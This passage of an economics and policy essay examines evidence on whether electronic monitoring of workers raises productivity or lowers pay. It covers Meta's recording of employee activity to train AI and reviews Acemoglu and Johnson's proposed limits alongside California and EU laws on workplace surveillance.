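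Cornelius König, a psychologist who reviewed the research in 2025, also found little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance. He thinks people work harder for a while and then get used to being monitored. Ravid adds that workers find ways around the monitoring, such as tapping a key now and then while reading a book at lunch.

This meta-analysis is the best general support available for Acemoglu's claim that monitoring adds little to output. But an average effect near zero can combine large gains in some jobs with losses in others. The meta-analysis also includes monitoring with very different purposes. Police body cameras, for example, aren't meant to make officers work faster. Laboratory volunteers have no job to lose, so results from them are weak evidence about monitoring backed by the threat of dismissal, which is the kind in Acemoglu's model.

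Some studies of real workplaces do find gains from monitoring. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants belonging to five companies that installed software to detect theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet have it. Theft fell, and sales rose by about 7 percent according to the 2013 working paper, mainly because existing staff changed their behavior, not because they were replaced. The gain in sales was far larger than the value of the theft prevented. Servers shared in that gain because higher sales brought them more tips, whereas a warehouse worker on an hourly wage would not benefit in this way.

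*Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with the owners of commuter minibuses in Kenya. The researchers fitted tracking devices to the vehicles and let randomly selected owners see the data through a phone app. Those owners changed the terms they offered their drivers, who then worked harder and took fewer risks with the vehicles. Costs fell and profits rose. Before the app, owners could see almost nothing of what their drivers did all day. Acemoglu's model allows better monitoring to increase total surplus in that situation, so the result contradicts the blanket label "so-so" more than it contradicts the model.

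The *Scientific American* article also describes a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. When top performers were allowed to switch off the monitoring software but not told why, their productivity dropped by nearly 20 percent. It did not drop when they were told that they had earned the privilege through impressive output. The large drop in the first case suggests that the software had been useful, but the second result shows that a few words of recognition could keep productivity up without it. This roughly matches what Acemoglu and Johnson's account of goodwill predicts. The study covered only strong performers, who may be the easiest to trust.

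Gains on the measure an employer tracks can come with losses elsewhere. A 2020 study described in the same article found that truck drivers under electronic monitoring were less likely to exceed the legal limit on driving hours but more likely to crash, possibly because they hurried to finish in time. However, an Australian mining company reported that headbands tracking brainwaves cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. That would be a real benefit to the miners, but the evidence is the company's own account, not a controlled study.

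Nearly all of this research predates current AI tools. The restaurant software flagged suspicious transactions, and the Kenyan devices tracked vehicles. In 2026 Burger King announced Patty, a chatbot in employees' headsets that registers whether cashiers say please and thank you. Older systems measured what was easy to count, which is one reason workers could game them. Software that can analyze conversations can assess more of the job. That could make monitoring more productive or more stressful than the older studies suggest, but those studies can't show which.

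### Pay

Acemoglu's most distinctive prediction is that closer monitoring lowers wages, and few researchers have tested it directly. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Supervision and Wages?*, James Rebitzer (1995) found lower wages among more closely supervised maintenance contractors in the US petrochemical industry. Efficiency-wage theory predicts this pattern, but the study covered supervision by people, and it compared wages between workers, not before and after a change in monitoring.

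The newer studies mostly measure things other than wages. Servers in the restaurant study earned more, but the increase came from customers' tips, so it is not evidence of what an employer would choose to pay. Amazon now says that its regular full-time operations staff earn an average base wage of more than $23 an hour, but that figure alone does not show whether monitoring lowers wages. Employers rarely cut current workers' pay, so if monitoring does lower wages, the effect would probably appear as smaller raises and lower offers to new hires, which a study lasting a few months could miss.

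### Recording work to train AI

Cullen and colleagues also tested their prediction that workers will hold back expertise once they know it can be used to train AI. In early 2025 they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. For a randomly chosen treatment group, the video also explained that AI can learn these skills from recordings of employees. The researchers then asked how willing participants were to document their work, demonstrate it on camera, accept more monitoring, or hand over relevant messages and AI prompts from personal accounts.

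The treatment group scored 35 percent higher on an index of unwillingness. They were also more likely to say they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but this difference was not statistically significant. Before the video, fewer than one in ten participants correctly answered all three questions about the role of human data in AI, so many were probably learning about it for the first time.

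These were statements of intention. Reluctance was weaker when the researchers asked participants for permission to use their answers to build an AI that could take surveys, which is work these people do for money. Most agreed, and the treatment group was only about 3 percent less willing than the control group. The treatment group also wanted about $13, or 25 percent, more than the control group to take a longer survey that would train such a system, though the difference was not statistically significant. The gap shrank to $4 when the researchers mentioned that they might use other people's data instead. People who dislike giving away their expertise may do it anyway if they expect a colleague to.

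In April 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told staff that it would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of its US employees, along with occasional images of their screens, to train its AI models. The models struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to internal memos quoted in the Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a report from the news agency Reuters. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed the purpose and said that the company would not use the data to assess performance. In a separate memo, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Meta was also preparing to lay off a tenth of its workforce.

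If Stone's assurance held, this was not monitoring in Acemoglu's sense, because nobody used the records to direct, judge or discipline the people who produced them. But it clearly illustrates the connection he and Johnson draw between surveillance and automation, since only company policy kept managers from using the recordings for both.

Meta at first gave employees no way to opt out of the program, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to thirty minutes at a time. Later that month it halted the program because it had left sensitive data exposed, Stan (2026) reported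 in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. An engineer had discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations. The program was still on hold in September. Meta said that participation would be optional if the program returned, but did not say whether it had trained any model on the data.

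## The limits on monitoring that he proposes

Meta stopped recording its employees because of a security failure, not because a law forbade the program. Acemoglu and Johnson propose firmer limits in chapter 11 of *Power and Progress*, though they do not want to ban data collection. They object when unaccountable companies or governments hold the data and use it to disempower people. They want to change the mix of inventions so that fewer serve automation and surveillance and more help people do their jobs. Their precedent is renewable energy, where public pressure, subsidies and regulation helped make expensive technologies cheap.

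They want governments to discourage the development and use of surveillance technology. An agency such as OSHA could write clear guidelines to prevent the most intrusive surveillance of employees. The federal government could also stop enforcing patents on technologies aimed at watching workers or citizens, and subsidize tools that protect workers' privacy. They discuss these proposals in about a paragraph and don't say which practices count as the most intrusive.

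They give more space to unions because they doubt that technology will change direction without countervailing power. One of their examples is the union election at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, which workers organized themselves and funded through GoFundMe. The organizers campaigned on excessive monitoring, short breaks and injuries. Winning an election gives a union the right to negotiate but does not guarantee a contract that limits monitoring.

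Acemoglu and Johnson also recommend looking at Germany, where unions bargain over wages for whole industries and elected works councils have a say in technology at each workplace. Under German law, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing technical systems to monitor workers' behavior or performance. This lets people who know the job judge a tool, which a national regulator would find difficult.

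### From the book to the 2026 paper

In *AI needs to be more ‘pro-worker.’ These 5 policies can help*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson summarized a 2023 memo, "Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?" The second of their five federal policies was to limit surveillance through updated OSHA rules. The first was to tax the employment of workers and the ownership of equipment or algorithms at equal rates. They do not connect the tax proposal with monitoring, but a higher tax on software would also make monitoring more expensive.

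Acemoglu told the Senate's homeland security committee in November 2023 that OSHA could regulate workplace surveillance to reduce the harm from excessive monitoring (*Written Testimony*, 2023). He also suggested giving workers and citizens property rights in their data. He offered thin evidence that monitoring harms workers and adds little to productivity, citing only a history of American manufacturing that ends in 1932 and chapter 9 of *Power and Progress*, which has no measurements of output.

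"Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence" still proposes limits on monitoring, but less prominently. None of the paper's nine policy directions is mainly about monitoring. Under the heading of worker voice, Acemoglu and colleagues write that health and safety rules "may need to be updated" to limit untested or insufficiently tested AI that could put workers at risk, including AI for intrusive monitoring. This is narrower than the book's proposal, because a tracking system that a company has run for years is hardly untested, even if it is harmful. The nine directions do not include the patent proposal or the subsidies for privacy tools.

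Another of the nine directions concerns what Acemoglu and colleagues call "expertise theft", which includes training AI on recordings of a firm's own employees. They want legal frameworks that support workers' ownership of their capabilities and creative output. Under such a law, Meta might have needed its employees' permission to train models on their clicks and keystrokes. But a right over training would not stop a manager from using the same recordings to discipline someone. It would also do little for a warehouse worker, because a count of parcels scanned per hour contains little expertise.

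Individual ownership might also be worth little, because an employer could require new hires to sign over their rights, as many already do with inventions. Acemoglu and Johnson discuss a similar weakness for users of online platforms in chapter 11. One person's data can usually substitute for another's, so a platform can buy each person's data cheaply. They therefore like the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's idea of "data unions", which would negotiate for many people at once. Cullen and colleagues' model of workplace data in *Labor as Capital* also supports collective ownership. The 2026 paper leaves open whether workers would hold their rights individually or together.

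### Telling harmful monitoring from the rest

Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that it is much harder to determine how people use digital technologies, and how these affect wages, inequality and surveillance, than to estimate how much greenhouse gas each energy source emits. Scientists could make such emissions estimates by the 1980s, and carbon taxes now rest on them. Acemoglu and Johnson's example of the difficulty is software that lets managers track their subordinates more efficiently. One could say that it helps people, since managers can do more with it, but it may also intensify surveillance. A few lines later, they write that whether a technology is used for monitoring is "fairly straightforward to ascertain."

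Both statements can be true if the second is only about whether monitoring takes place. An inspector can examine a warehouse's software and see that it logs each worker's pace, but finding out whether this logging lowers pay or causes injuries requires a kind of research that hardly exists yet.

To prevent the "most intrusive" surveillance, a regulator has to rank practices by how much harm they do. To discourage the development of a tool, officials have to judge it before any employer has used it. Acemoglu and colleagues reached no firm verdict on Empowerment Companion, the cleaners' assistant, because so much depends on how employers use it. The survey evidence also suggests that the harm from monitoring depends on its use. A rule about what employers do with the data therefore seems more workable than a rule about which tools may exist.

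### Patents and privacy tools

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. If the owners of surveillance patents lost that power, they would earn less from new tools, and some companies might not develop them. But anyone could then copy the tools that already exist, and competition would push down their price. In Acemoglu's model, cheaper monitoring leads firms to monitor more and pay workers less. The proposal could therefore increase the use of existing surveillance tools in the short term, even if it slowed the invention of new ones.

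The effect on invention may be small as well. A company that builds a tracking system for its own warehouses profits from using it, even if a competitor copies it. Software vendors can keep their code secret and charge for a subscription. The proposal would matter most for devices that are expensive to develop and easy to imitate, and little of the software that employers use today fits that description.

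The policy would also probably require Congress to change the law, because the federal government does not generally enforce patents for their owners, who have to sue infringers themselves. Acemoglu and Johnson want the policy to include patents filed in China, but a Chinese patent has no force in the United States unless its owner also obtains an American one.

Subsidies for privacy tools would not make surveillance cheaper, but workers may be unable to use the tools. A warehouse worker cannot install privacy software on the company's scanner without permission. The subsidies might do more if they went to systems that employers would choose themselves, such as software that measures the flow of parcels through a building without keeping a record of each worker. Employers who want individual records to discipline workers would still have no reason to switch.

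### What OSHA could do

OSHA can set binding standards for hazards at work, but since a 1980 Supreme Court ruling it has first had to show that a hazard poses a significant risk. Injuries caused by an enforced pace could meet that test, but lower pay could not, and neither could a loss of autonomy unless it damaged workers' health. OSHA's powers therefore fit the physical harm that Acemoglu describes much better than rent shifting, which is the center of his economic argument.

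Employers could challenge even a rule about injuries. In 2000 OSHA issued a standard on ergonomics, meant to reduce injuries from repetitive movements and heavy lifting. Congress repealed it the next year under a law that bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. Employers would probably argue that a standard on the pace of warehouse work was too similar.

OSHA can also cite employers for serious, recognized hazards that no specific standard covers, but it has to prove each case. Washington State's regulator brought a similar case against Amazon and failed to prove it. The "guidelines" the book mentions would not be binding unless OSHA turned them into a standard. Most gig drivers would fall outside such a standard because OSHA protects employees, not independent contractors. When Acemoglu told the Senate that OSHA "could be tasked" with regulating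 surveillance, he may have meant that Congress should give the agency new powers.

### California's laws

California already limits what employers can do with some monitoring data. Its warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*, the law covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. It defines a quota as a speed or amount of work that employees must meet or risk a penalty, such as a bad review, reduced hours or dismissal.

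Employers must describe each quota in writing. They may not enforce one that prevents people from taking meal and rest breaks, following safety rules or using the bathroom, including the time it takes to walk there. Employees who think a quota has kept them from taking breaks or working safely can demand the last 90 days of their own speed data. If the employer punishes someone within 90 days of that person's first request in a year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise.

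AB 701 still lets warehouses track workers, but it limits the penalties and gives workers access to records that they can use as evidence, so officials don't have to decide whether a scanner is a good or bad technology. Employers can still set a fast pace as long as workers can take their breaks and follow the safety rules.

The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* describes the first year of enforcement. By December 19, 2022, the office had received 168 reports of violations. In 93 of them, workers or members of the public alleged that a quota kept workers from complying with safety standards, and in 87 they alleged that one interfered with bathroom use. The office wrote to 1,105 employers and got answers from 361. Inspectors then visited 654 workplaces. These figures show that officials were looking for violations, but not how many they confirmed or whether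 fewer people got hurt. The office did not yet have data on quotas at the warehouses with high injury rates.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws on AI at work. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The law could protect people from faulty data, but a manager who confirms that someone missed a target can still dismiss them.

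A second law, AB 1883, bans the use of AI surveillance tools to recognize or predict employees' emotional states or to collect data from their nervous systems, according to the text on CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). The penalty is up to $500 per violation. Employers may still use surveillance tools to ensure safety, so the fatigue-tracking headbands that the Australian mining company reported on might remain legal. Burger King's Patty might also be allowed if it only registers polite words and doesn't infer feelings.

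Earlier versions of the bill would have restricted the use of facial recognition to discipline workers, banned inferences from the way people walk, and prohibited surveillance tools that infer religion or disability. One version would also have let employees sue. Legislators removed all of these provisions. The final law doesn't restrict the tracking of speed, breaks or location, the practices that Acemoglu and Johnson describe at Amazon.

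The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, complaining that it imposed notification requirements on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools," according to the trade publication HR Dive. The same objection applies to Acemoglu's proposals. A general rule on monitoring would also cover harmless tools, because a scheduling calendar collects data on workers just as a timer for bathroom breaks does. Narrow laws avoid this problem but leave most monitoring unregulated.

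Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center welcomed the new laws as a breakthrough. She told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. Her statement overlooks AB 701, but it is nearly true for offices and shops. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both SB 947 and AB 1883. Unions can thus win limits for people they do not represent, a form of countervailing power that workplace bargaining alone would not provide.

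### European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who find work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing apps. Article 7, as published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2024), bars platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers also gain the right to learn about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

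The directive also creates a presumption of employment, which a platform can rebut, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*. This matters for monitoring because people the law treats as self-employed often lack employees' protections.

Most of these rights do not yet exist in practice. A directive requires national governments to pass their own laws, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four member states missed the deadline of December 2, 2026. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the only countries with the required laws. It puts the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. The directive does not cover warehouse workers hired in the ordinary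 way.

The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies directly in every member state, and to ordinary employers as well as platforms. But like AB 1883, it restricts a type of inference, so it doesn't stop employers from counting how many parcels someone packs in an hour.

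### Pay

None of these laws sets pay, although in Acemoglu's model a wage floor would protect pay and reduce monitoring. In *Power and Progress*, however, Acemoglu and Johnson say that minimum wages do not directly redirect technology. They support modest increases, such as raising the federal minimum gradually from $7.25 an hour to $15, but warn that higher minimums could backfire by encouraging firms to automate.

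At Amazon, a $15 minimum wage would probably have changed little, because the company was already paying that much and monitoring workers closely. It would matter more at employers that pay less. For better-paid warehouse jobs, a union that could negotiate over both wages and the use of tracking data might achieve more than a legal minimum, if it could get the company to sign a contract.
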